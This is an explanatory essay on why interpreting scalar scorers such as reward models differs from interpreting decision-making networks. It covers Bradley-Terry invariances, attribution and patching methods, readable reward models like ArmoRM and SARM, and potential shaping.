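# Why explaining a scoring function differs from explaining a decision-maker

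## Scorers, decision-makers and the methods used to explain them

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained neural network produces the outputs it does. Some networks are scorers, which return one number for an input such as an answer to a question or a position in a game. Others are decision-makers, which choose an output such as a move or the next word of a sentence. Researchers use much the same tools on both. But a score often means something only in comparison with other scores, and then it is unclear what an explanation of a single score would explain.

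### Networks that rate and networks that choose

Call a network a *scorer* if its output is one number rating its input, and a *decision-maker* if its output selects among alternatives.

The most familiar scorer today is the reward model, which rates a response to a prompt. Developers use it to train another model or filter its responses. Lambert (2026) describes the usual construction in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Engineers add a small linear layer, the "head", to a language model. The head turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or a piece of one) of the response into a number. Another scorer is the value head, the part of a game-playing agent that estimates how much reward the agent will still collect from the current state s. This is V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where the r's are the rewards to come and the discount γ, at most 1, can make later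 rewards count for less. A verifier, which estimates whether an answer or one step of a chain of reasoning is correct, is also a scorer, as is a toxicity classifier with a single output.

The policy of an Atari agent is a decision-maker that takes in the screen and assigns a probability to each joystick action. A language model does the same with tokens. It computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws the next token from them. Decision-makers and scorers are often used together. When developers train a chatbot with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the chatbot is the policy, a reward model scores its finished responses, and a value function estimates the reward still to come at each token.

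A judge is a mixed case. It is a language model prompted to evaluate a text, and it reports its evaluation by choosing a token. Lambert reproduces a well-known judging prompt in which the model must end with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. Other judges give a digit, and researchers can turn the choice of digit back into a score. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used the expected digit for open models, weighting each digit by the probability the judge gave it, and the average of ten sampled digits for closed models. Some judges write a critique before scoring, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes, so the final score depends on many earlier token choices.

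### What training on comparisons fixes

Most reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developers fit the network to these picks with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. Each item has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. With the strengths written as exponentials of scores, this becomes

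P(A preferred to B) = e^r(x,A) / (e^r(x,A) + e^r(x,B)) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)),

where x is the prompt and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the annotators' picks.

A toy reward model gives 5 points if the prompt is about code, 2 points if the answer is correct, and half a point per hundred words. Somebody asks a coding question and gets three answers.

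| Answer | Correct | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 200 | 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 |
| B | no | 400 | 5 + 0 + 2 = 7 |
| C | no | 100 | 5 + 0 + 0.5 = 5.5 |

The model predicts that annotators will prefer A to B with probability σ(8 − 7) ≈ 0.73, and A to C with probability σ(8 − 5.5) ≈ 0.92. The 5 points for code cancel in both subtractions, so the predictions would be the same if code were worth 0 points or minus 40.

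Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a quantity C(x) that depends only on the prompt to any reward model r leaves every score difference within a prompt unchanged, so the new model fits the data exactly as well as the old one. This was a practical problem for them because they wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum of their scores, which is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). They therefore added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

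Comparisons are restricted to a single prompt because of the way people collect data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that the formula doesn't require this restriction, and they see no inherent advantage in it. If annotators also compared answers about code with answers about cooking, the loss would depend on the difference between the two prompts' score levels. With enough comparisons linking the prompts, only one constant for the whole model would remain free.

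Even the score differences within a prompt are less well determined than the formula suggests. A difference of 1 between A and B corresponds to annotators choosing A 73 percent of the time, so the size of the gap is inferred from how often annotators disagree. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a version of this for agents that act over many steps. They show that noisy comparisons of the Bradley-Terry type carry information about the size of differences, whereas noiseless comparisons carry information only about order. They add that the result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on unlimited data. Real datasets are far from unlimited, and Sun and colleagues note that a typical response is compared with another only once.

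Training on absolute targets fixes the level of a scorer's output. Engineers train a value head by regression on the rewards that agents later collect. If the head estimates 17 and the agent then collects 12, the error is 5, regardless of the head's output for other screens. A verifier or a toxicity classifier learns from labels on single examples, and shifting its output makes its probabilities wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on such "pointwise" labels do not have the free C(x). A network's name does not indicate whether its level is fixed. Lambert discusses models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. These have been called outcome reward models, a name for a type of verifier, but they are Bradley-Terry models and have the same free level.

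Developers can also train a reward model by regression on human ratings, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give an identity that isolates what this adds. Write e for the error on one response, that is, its score minus its rating. Over the responses to one prompt,

mean of e² = mean of (e − ē)² + (mean score − mean rating)²,

where ē is the average error. Adding a constant to all the scores for the prompt leaves the spread of the errors alone and changes only the squared gap between the means. That gap is the part of the regression loss that ties down the prompt's level, and a loss built on differences within a prompt has nothing like it. The choice between the two kinds of training seems to matter in other ways as well. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares them on responses that carry both sorts of annotation and finds regression well ahead, although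 earlier work had found the two about equal in models of around 70 billion parameters.

### What training leaves open and what a use ignores

Skalse and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity*, which is whatever training leaves undetermined about a score, from *ambiguity tolerance*, which is whatever a particular use of the score ignores. Let f(R) be the unlimited data that a reward function R would generate, and g(R) the result that a user wants to compute from R. Training cannot distinguish reward functions with the same f, and the user has no reason to distinguish those with the same g. The data are therefore good enough for the use exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂) guarantees g(R₁) = g(R₂). Scorers that give different numbers but have the same g are *equivalent* for that use, though they may not be for another.

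Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It ignores C(x), so Bradley-Terry training is good enough for it in this respect. It ignores a great deal more besides: scores of 100, 2 and 1 for A, B and C would lead to the same pick as 8, 7 and 5.5. Reinforcement learning against a reward model is less forgiving. The usual objective is the expected score minus λ times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. C(x) adds the same amount whatever the policy does, and so drops out, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ and will usually change the policy that comes out. (Where reward arrives step by step there is a further harmless change, potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′ and alters values without altering the order of policies.)

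Other uses do depend on C(x). Suppose a developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the best-scoring ones as training data. The toy model gives 4 points to a correct 400-word answer about cooking. A filter that keeps three of the four answers will keep A, B and C, two of which are wrong, and drop the cooking answer. Without the 5-point bonus for code, the cooking answer would come first and the filter would drop C. Thresholds also depend on C(x). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a single Bradley-Terry score has no probabilistic meaning, and that using it as a safety gate or to route queries between models therefore requires a separate calibration step.

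Evidence suggests that the level of a model trained on comparisons is not just noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six open reward models and used each to select the top-scoring 30 percent of a pool of responses that humans had rated from 0 to 4. They then repeated the selection after subtracting, for each prompt, the model's average score on a separate set of reference responses. This subtraction cannot change any ranking within a prompt, yet the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. The three models trained on pairwise preferences each lost at least 0.15. Their scores therefore carried information about which prompts had good answers, in a component that their loss did not constrain. This is probably because a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so whatever raises a good answer's score above a bad one's also raises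 scores on prompts whose answers are mostly good. The size of the effect must depend on how much response quality varies between prompts, which accounted for about a quarter of the variation in human ratings in this pool.

Training can leave much more undetermined than a constant added to all of a prompt's scores. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size, which differed only in the random seeds used for pretraining or fine-tuning. Their accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution barely differed, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points for any task and size. But on the two tasks with human preference data, models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. An added constant can't explain this disagreement, because it doesn't change which response scores highest.

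### Four methods of explanation

*Input attribution* divides an output among the parts of the input. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as a pixel or a token's representation changes slightly. Masking methods remove a part and run the network again. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average the effect of adding a part over all possible orders of adding the parts. Masking and Shapley values also require a baseline, which defines what it means for a part to be absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, points out that attribution identifies influential inputs but not how the network processes them. It also notes that different methods can give quite different answers for the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the network's own parameters, which casts doubt on them as explanations of that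 network.

A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a network's internal activations to predict some property of the input. For the toy reward model, they might test whether an inner layer encodes that an answer is correct. High accuracy means that the property can be read from that layer, but not that the network uses it. Activations can contain information that no later layer uses, and a flexible probe may compute the property itself. A standard precaution is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much better it does on the real ones. Researchers can also erase the direction the probe has found and check whether the network's behaviour changes. If it does, the information probably mattered, provided the erasure did not damage anything else. Unchanged behaviour does not rule out that the network uses the information, because it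 may hold a second copy.

*Direct attribution* splits the output of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, into contributions from its components. Each component adds its output to a running sum, which a linear readout at the end turns into the network's output. If the components add vectors h₁, h₂, … and the readout direction is w, the output is w·h₁ + w·h₂ + …, and each term is one component's direct contribution. In a reward model, w is the weight vector of the scalar head. In a language model, it is the direction for a token, or the difference between the directions for two tokens. The sum is exact only if one holds fixed the normalisation step that usually comes before the readout, and each term omits the component's effects through later components. The logit lens, a related method, applies the final readout to the running sum at earlier layers. Barez and colleagues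 caution that the state at those layers may not be in the right format for the readout, and that the result shows what one can recover from the state, which may differ from what the network uses.

*Activation patching* intervenes. The experimenter runs the network on an input x, replaces the activations of some components S with activations from another run (or with zeros, or with an average), lets the rest of the computation proceed, and records

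effect of S = M(normal run) − M(patched run),

where M is a single number computed from the output. This is causal evidence, which the other three methods do not supply in their plain forms, except that masking intervenes on the input. It still has limits. The effect depends on which replacement the experimenter chose, a component with a backup elsewhere can appear to do nothing, and a large effect shows that a component matters without showing what it computes. Many patching experiments aim to find a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections that accounts causally for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues put the typical share of behavioural variance that a circuit explains at 60 to 80 percent. They also recommend patching as a check on attribution: if the scores that a method assigns to components are right, they should correlate with the measured effects.

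The experimenter has to choose M. For a language model, a common choice is the logit of the right token minus the logit of a wrong one, so the experiment is already about a preference between two options. A reward model produces a single number for each response, and the obvious choice is to explain that number.

The obvious way to explain answer A's score of 8 in the toy example is to compare it with a baseline, here an incorrect, empty answer to a prompt that is not about code. The toy model adds its three terms, so masking and Shapley values both attribute 5 points to the prompt, 2 to correctness and 1 to length. By this account, A scored well mainly because the prompt was about code. The arithmetic is right, but B and C received the same 5 points, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt would have fitted any other number equally well. Best-of-n sampling would pick A whatever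 that number was, while a filter across prompts would depend on it heavily. It is therefore unclear which number, if any, an explanation of the reward model should be about.

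## The view that the usual methods carry over and scorers are easier

The simplest answer is to explain the number the network outputs. On this view, methods developed for language models also work on reward models and are easier to use there. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, supports this view with a software library that adapts the logit lens, direct attribution, activation patching and related tools. Nadaf expects reward models to be easier because there is one number to explain instead of a distribution over some 50,000 tokens, because preference data already come in pairs to compare, and because the network itself fixes the direction to measure along.

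### One direction for every measurement

Each layer of a transformer adds two things to the running sum that direct attribution splits up: the output of an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of an MLP sublayer, which processes each token on its own. Write h₀ for the vector at the response's last token before the first layer, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ for what the two sublayers of layer ℓ add. The final vector is

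h = h₀ + Σ (a_ℓ + m_ℓ).

Where a language model has a readout matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary, a reward model has a single row, the weight vector w_r of its head, and a constant b_r, so

r = w_r·h + b_r = w_r·h₀ + Σ (w_r·a_ℓ + w_r·m_ℓ) + b_r.

With 32 layers this gives 65 contributions, which together with b_r add up to the score.

Nadaf calls this decomposition exact, but it leaves out the normalisation step before the head. Both reward models in the study build on Llama, Meta's family of open language models, whose normalisation divides h by its root-mean-square size ρ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The true score is (w_r∘g)·h/ρ + b_r, where g holds the gains and ∘ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Putting g into the direction and dividing every term by ρ makes the sum exact. This is easy, but ρ depends on all the components, so a component can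 also raise the score by making ρ smaller. Language models have the same complication, so it doesn't count against scorers in particular.

Most of Nadaf's results concern the difference between the scores of a preferred and a rejected response. Its structure differs from that of the difference between two logits, the usual target in a language model. With u_A and u_B for the matrix rows of two tokens,

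language model: (u_A − u_B)·h,
reward model: w_r·(h_A − h_B).

The language model has one internal state and two directions. The reward model has only one direction, so a researcher doesn't have to choose tokens, but must compare internal states from two separate runs on texts that may have little in common.

### Where the preference appears

Nadaf's reward lens, the counterpart of the logit lens, projects the running sum onto w_r after each layer. For a pair of responses, it produces a curve that ends at the final difference in scores. Nadaf records the depth, as a fraction of the network's layers, at which the curve first reaches half its final value. He tested two models on about 695 pairs each from RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The models were Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has an ordinary single-score head, and ArmoRM,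 which combines 19 labelled scores.

| Pairs about | Skywork: depth | Skywork: final difference | ArmoRM: depth | ArmoRM: final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.90 | 9.4 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 6.4 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 5.2 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.02 |

Nadaf reads the Skywork figures as a sign of one preference mechanism that the network assembles near its output, and the earlier, more scattered ArmoRM figures as a sign of its many objectives. The second reading is doubtful. ArmoRM's developers took the layers of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, froze them and fitted the 19 scores on top, so having many objectives can't have changed what the layers compute. What differs is the direction of projection. For ArmoRM the library uses the average of the 19 heads' directions, which isn't the direction of the model's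 actual score for any particular prompt. The final differences along this average are also tiny, and half of a tiny difference is a low bar that chance fluctuations in earlier layers can clear. In the table, ArmoRM's depth falls in exactly the same order as its final difference. (Four rows can't prove much, but one could test the idea by projecting the same states onto the head of the original Bradley-Terry model.)

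The Skywork result is steadier and varies little between pairs. It fits the contributions in the sum, since the last MLP sublayer's contribution is among the ten largest for at least 198 of the 200 pairs on each of the three topics Nadaf lists. But a late rise might mean only that the information is not in a form the head can read until late in the network, the weakness of the logit lens that Barez and colleagues describe. Nadaf also found that the size of a component's contribution does not predict the effect of patching it.

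### Concepts, features and ready-made pairs

If w_r is the direction of higher reward, we can measure how far it points towards a concept. Nadaf derived directions for six concepts from contrasting examples and measured the cosine of each with w_r. Nadaf then added each concept's direction v to the running sum, at strengths α from −2 to 2, and recorded the change in reward. On Skywork, the change was almost perfectly linear in α. "Agreement" had a cosine of 0.34 and a slope of 1.00 reward units per unit of α, and "hedging", the lowest, had 0.245 and 0.71. The slopes on ArmoRM were about a hundred times smaller.

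The intervention that produced these lines mostly measured the cosine again. Since w_r·(h + αv) = w_r·h + α|w_r||v|cos(w_r, v), if the added vector reaches the head more or less unchanged, the response has to be a straight line with a slope proportional to the cosine. Dividing each of the six Skywork slopes by its cosine gives between 2.8 and 3.0. Confidence and hedging also both raise the reward, which is odd because they are near opposites. Perhaps the examples used to find all six directions shared something else, such as being longer or better written. In a separate test with two or three pairs per trait, Skywork gave lower scores to the longer and more confident versions, although verbosity and confidence both had positive slopes.

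Linear methods capture part of what reward models learn. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines biases in five strong reward models, including biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and sorts them by whether a linear intervention can reduce them. Such an intervention reduces some simple biases with few labelled examples and without harming the model's general quality, but it doesn't reduce other biases.

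A finer division uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. These directions, or features, often have a recognisable meaning. If h ≈ Σ f_i d_i + c, where f_i is the activation of feature i, d_i its direction and c a constant vector, then

r ≈ Σ f_i (w_r·d_i) + w_r·c + b_r.

The number w_r·d_i is the reward per unit of feature i, and computing it takes only the weights, without running the reward model. A language model would have a separate number for each feature and token. This simplification is probably the clearest practical gain from having one output, although for features in earlier layers the formula omits their effects through later layers.

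Nadaf had not yet tested this formula, but others have looked for features of this kind. *SAFER* (2025) describes applying a sparse autoencoder to an existing reward model and keeping the features given the top rating for relevance to safety. In *SparseRM* (2025), which builds a scorer from the features of an ordinary chat model, four of the ten strongest features for truthfulness concern whether a statement is correct. One of the ten is described as "WRONG, untrue remarks", and another concerns joking and pranks.

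To patch activations in a language model, a researcher has to construct the input for the second run, such as by changing a name in the prompt. Nadaf points out that a preference pair supplies both inputs. Copying a component's activations from the rejected response into the run on the preferred response tests whether the score depends on that component. Copying in the other direction tests whether the component is enough to raise the score.

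Patching results from ready-made pairs are harder to interpret, though. When a researcher changes only one name, any effect must come from that name. Two natural responses may differ in length, tone, content and correctness, so a large patching effect doesn't show which difference caused it. Their tokens also don't line up. The library copies activations position by position for as far as both texts extend, so the fortieth word of one response may receive the state of an unrelated word in the other. If the preferred response is longer, its last token, where the head computes the score, keeps its own activations, and patching the final MLP sublayer can't change the score. A researcher can avoid these problems by writing pairs that differ in one respect, but language models require the same work.

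### Are objectives simpler than the means of reaching them?

Another argument for scorers is that they compute an objective, and an agent's objective may be simpler than its way of achieving it. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) suggest this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, using an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive at the airport even though he can't predict any of the turns.

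Michaud and colleagues expect human objectives to be too complicated to write down by hand. But they expect that complexity to stay constant or rise slowly while agents rapidly become more complicated, so the advantage of studying the reward function should increase. They also argue that when a trained agent behaves badly, researchers often can't tell from its behaviour alone whether the reward function was wrong or the training failed to optimise a good one. Inspecting the reward function directly can distinguish the two.

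The airport example works because the passenger already knows the goal and can state it in a few words. A reward model has to recognise the goal in any text it receives. "The proof is correct" is a short description, but checking a proof can take a lot of computation. The toy reward model from the previous section hides this difficulty because it looks up correctness in a column of a table, whereas a real network has to compute it.

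Reward models are also not generally smaller than the models they train. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note that developers commonly use reward models at least as complex as the policy, often with the same architecture and starting weights. This, they say, makes it hard to apply the classical arguments for learning rewards, which assume a relatively simple class of reward functions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model still has about 7.5 billion parameters after a scalar head replaces its vocabulary matrix.

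A large network can still compute a simple function, and evidence from Swamy and colleagues suggests that reward models may do so. They trained models to summarise posts using human preferences. Some models learned directly from the preferences. For others, the researchers first trained a reward model on the same preferences, from the same starting weights, and then used it to rank new samples for further training. The two methods should give the same result if the policies and reward models can express the same functions and training is perfect, but the models trained with a reward model did better. After testing several other explanations, the researchers favoured the explanation that judging a summary is a simpler function than writing one, and therefore easier to learn. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of n summaries about as well as one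 of the policy's size, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement.

This supports the argument from simplicity, but "simple" here means that a shallower circuit could compute the function, or that a network could learn it from fewer examples. Neither guarantees that a person could understand the function. The result also comes from one task, and reward models of different sizes might perform equally well because the same preference data limits them all.

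A reward model's scores also reflect things that nobody put into its preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement higher on 27 positive prompts, and those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed on 27 negative prompts, such as ones asking for the worst thing ever. The researchers found the same split in the token probabilities of the underlying language models, and it persisted when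 they trained new reward models on identical data. So even if the annotators' objective were simple, an explanation of the reward model would also have to cover what it retained from pretraining.

This study also suggests that a scorer isn't always easier to inspect. To compare all one-word answers, the researchers had to run each reward model once for every token in its vocabulary, whereas a language model gives a probability for every token in a single run.

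### Scorers built to be readable

Developers can also try to make a scorer readable by design. Some have trained reward functions in the form of decision trees, though *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that such forms can reduce performance. Two recent reward models use a large network in which only the last step is readable.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, the model with 19 scores. Each of its heads is a linear function of the network's final state, fitted to ratings of one quality, such as truthfulness, verbosity or the readability of code. A small second network, the gate, reads only the prompt and gives each head a weight, so that safety can count for more when the prompt invites a dangerous answer. The weights are never negative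 and add up to 1. Most heads turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, so the developers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, chosen to bring the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. The final score is

R(x, y) = Σ g_i(x) (r_i(x, y) − λ_i r_verbosity(x, y)),

with g_i for the gate's weights and λ_i for the corrections. Since g_i depends on the prompt alone, two answers to one prompt get the same weights, and the difference between their scores splits neatly into 19 terms. Readability didn't cost accuracy: ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its layers.

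The meaning of each term depends on the labels its head was trained to predict. The "honesty" head predicts GPT-4's ratings for honesty, while the "correctness" head predicts human annotators' ratings for correctness. The heads are linear probes, except that the model uses their outputs. An independent audit tested whether the heads measure what their names suggest, by counting how often each head gave the higher score to the answer people had preferred in a pair. On 800 pairs from a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful or the less harmful answer, the audit reported that only one of the 19 heads predicted human judgement above chance. It reported that 17 heads did so on RewardBench, and 18 on pairs from HelpSteer2, a collection of answers that people had rated on five qualities.

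These counts overstate the contrast. The stated condition for passing was an accuracy of at least 65 percent, which is well above chance. Heads with 61, 60 and 57 percent failed on the first dataset, although with 800 pairs anything above about 54 percent is unlikely to be luck. On HelpSteer2, the auditor gives figures for five of the heads that passed, and four of these are below 65 percent, so the auditor must have used a looser condition to get the count of 18. Some of the audit's labels are also wrong. "Engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness" are not among the 19 objectives that Wang and colleagues list. This doesn't affect the counts, but what the audit reports about one head might be true of a different one.

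The auditor also tested the heads without the correction for verbosity. On the first dataset, the verbosity head matched the annotators' choices only 39 percent of the time, so the annotators seem to have tended to choose the less wordy answer. Heads whose scores still partly reflect verbosity would then match less often too, which may be why the helpfulness head reached only 43 percent. A head can also accurately measure the quality it is meant to measure while people choose answers for some other reason.

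A better test used HelpSteer2 pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on one quality and by at most one point on each of the other four. The verbosity head was right on 95 percent of 200 such pairs, and the complexity head on 86 percent of 35. A mislabelled head would be unlikely to do so well. Accuracy was much lower for helpfulness (67 percent), coherence (67 percent) and correctness (65 percent). The evidence for the labels is therefore good for properties visible on the surface of a text and weaker for the ones people most want a reward model to measure, though human ratings of helpfulness may be noisier than ratings of verbosity.

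Another problem with dividing a score among these heads is that the helpfulness and correctness heads had a rank correlation of 0.94 across 1,600 answers. If two heads nearly always rise and fall together, the gate can move weight from one to the other with little effect on which answer wins, but the explanation changes from "it was helpful" to "it was correct".

The other readable model, SARM, does not use labelled ratings. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, using the last token of each of 50 million text sequences. They then removed all the later layers and attached a linear head to the features, so the score is r = Σ z_i w_i, where z_i is the activation of feature i and w_i is its weight. They trained the head and the remaining layers on ordinary preference pairs, with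 the autoencoder's encoder frozen. In the version built from the 8-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. Unlike Nadaf's decomposition of an existing reward model, this sum has no approximation error and omits no later layers.

The weights often look sensible. A feature for harmful advice has a weight of −0.00088, and one for calculations and programming has +0.00080. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, the scores of good answers to safety prompts rose and other scores barely moved. SARM is also accurate, scoring 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, against 71.8 for the Skywork model. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered SARM's accuracy to 68.4, so the learned features contribute something.

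The feature names may not be accurate. GPT-4o wrote them after reading texts that activate each feature, and the examples for "ethical considerations" include a polite closing line that invites further questions. Training could also have changed what the features respond to, because it updated the layers beneath the frozen encoder.

Even with perfect names, the programming feature would behave like the 5 points for code in the toy reward model if all answers to a coding question activated it equally. Programming could then appear near the top of an explanation of one answer's raw score but would be absent from an explanation of why that answer beat another. Because SARM learned from comparisons, preferred answers probably activate the feature somewhat more strongly, but its weight alone doesn't distinguish that effect from the amount every answer to the question receives.

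## The view that equivalent reward functions should get the same explanation

On this view, an explanation of a reward function should not change when the function changes in a way that makes no difference to the result of using its scores. The explanation of the toy reward model would therefore leave out the 5 points for code whenever they make no such difference. The view grew out of research on agents in games and simple mazes, where Michaud and colleagues found that standard methods could describe a reward network correctly and still give the wrong idea of how well an agent trained on it would do.

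### A reward network that looked for missing goals

Michaud and colleagues trained their reward networks by regression on the true rewards for an expert agent's moves. Their first environment, CoinFlipGoal, is a gridworld, a small grid that the agent crosses one square at a time. A goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent moves onto the goal and 0 otherwise. The network receives two greyscale images of 11 by 11 pixels, showing the grid before (s) and after (s′) the move.

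The program that computes the true reward finds the goal in s, because the agent covers it in s′. But a saliency map, which plots the size of the output's gradient at each pixel, showed that the network depended mainly on s′. The researchers guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal is visible in s′ and 1 if not. In CoinFlipGoal the goal disappears exactly when the agent stands on it, so this shortcut always gives the right answer.

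To test the guess, they made counterfactual inputs, images that would not normally occur in play.

| Hand-made input | True reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent has just reached one | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goals | 1 | large and negative |

The first two results fit the shortcut. The third suggests that the network computes something closer to 1 minus the number of visible goals.

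The researchers then built TwoGoals, an environment with a goal in each corner and the same true reward. The learned reward was now about 0 instead of 1 when the agent reached a goal, and slightly negative instead of 0 elsewhere, so it failed to predict the true reward. Yet agents trained with PPO on the learned reward earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the true reward.

Counting visible goals would explain this. An agent standing on one goal leaves one visible, and an agent anywhere else leaves two, so reaching a goal still raises the output. The outputs have moved down and closer together, but neither change affects which policy is best if episodes have a fixed length. (If episodes end at the goal, the negative outputs also encourage the agent to hurry, which does no harm here.)

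This freedom comes from how the reward is used, not from how it was trained, since regression would have penalised the shift if any training images had contained two goals.

### Reading the score in Seaquest

The same researchers trained reward networks for two Atari games, again by regression. Each network took the four latest frames as input. To find out which parts of the screen mattered, they blurred one region at a time and recorded the change in predicted reward. The ball mattered most in Breakout, and the score display mattered most in Seaquest.

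The difference arises because Seaquest updates the display in the same frame as the reward, so the network only has to detect a change in the digits. Breakout updates the display one step later, which is too late to help. When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout network's outputs stayed correct and the Seaquest network's became much noisier, as expected from the blurring results.

They also trained PPO agents for 10 million steps with and without the display and measured the true return.

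| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Without the display, Seaquest agents trained on the noisy learned reward kept 76 percent of their earlier return. Breakout agents kept 63 percent, although their reward network still worked properly. So the blurring experiment predicted which outputs would change but not which agents would lose more of their return. These returns are rough evidence, since the table gives no margins of error. Removing the display also cut the return of Seaquest agents trained on the true reward by almost half, although the true reward doesn't depend on what the screen shows. The agents may have used the display themselves, or returns may vary a lot from run to run.

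Michaud and colleagues conclude that existing methods for explaining rewards treat all changes in output as equally important. Multiplying every reward by a large constant changes the outputs greatly but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the outputs only slightly, yet send the agent to a different state. They suggest that these methods need a notion of difference that accounts for how a change in reward affects the best policy.

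They also imagine adding an object to their gridworld that removes every goal block when the agent reaches it. The learned reward would lead the agent straight to this object, and the agent would then earn a true return of 0. The saliency map and the hand-made images give the information needed to foresee this failure. An explanation that treated the learned and true rewards as the same because agents in TwoGoals did equally well on both would hide it. Whether two rewards are equivalent therefore depends on the environments where developers might use them.

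### Potential shaping

Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, is harmless in every environment. The potential Φ can give each state any number. Over n steps the discounted additions come to

Σ γᵗ (γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀),

where t runs from 0 to n − 1. Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards 0 as the steps continue. (Where episodes end, the final state must have a potential of 0.) This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. No policy can affect where it starts, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and their order stays the same.

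An agent is in a corridor with a door at one end. The base reward is zero everywhere, the discount γ is 0.9, and Φ is minus the distance to the door. A step from distance 3 to distance 2 then earns 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2. The next two steps earn 1.1 and 1.0, so the discounted total is 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1.0 = 3. An agent that stands still at distance 3 forever earns 0.9 × (−3) + 3 = 0.3 per step, and its discounted total is also 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.

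The shaped reward is four times as large for a step towards the door as for standing still, yet it gives an agent no reason to prefer one over the other. Input attribution on single steps would attribute the reward to the agent's distance from the door. That explanation would be correct about the function but misleading about what the function encourages.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes the optimal policies. They also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates with its qualifications: without assumptions about the environment or the original reward, only shaping, multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant are sure to preserve the optimal policies. Someone who does not know where a reward function will be used can therefore safely ignore only these changes.

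Shaping also affects value heads. It subtracts Φ(s) from the true value of each state, so in the corridor, where Φ is −3 at distance 3, the value at that distance rises from 0 to 3. It subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in that state. Skalse and colleagues show that the advantage of an action, meaning its value minus the value of the state, therefore does not change.

The free quantity C(x) in a chatbot reward model is the simplest case of shaping. If we treat the prompt as the starting state and the complete response as a single action that ends the episode, the final potential is 0 and shaping adds −Φ(x) to the score of every response.

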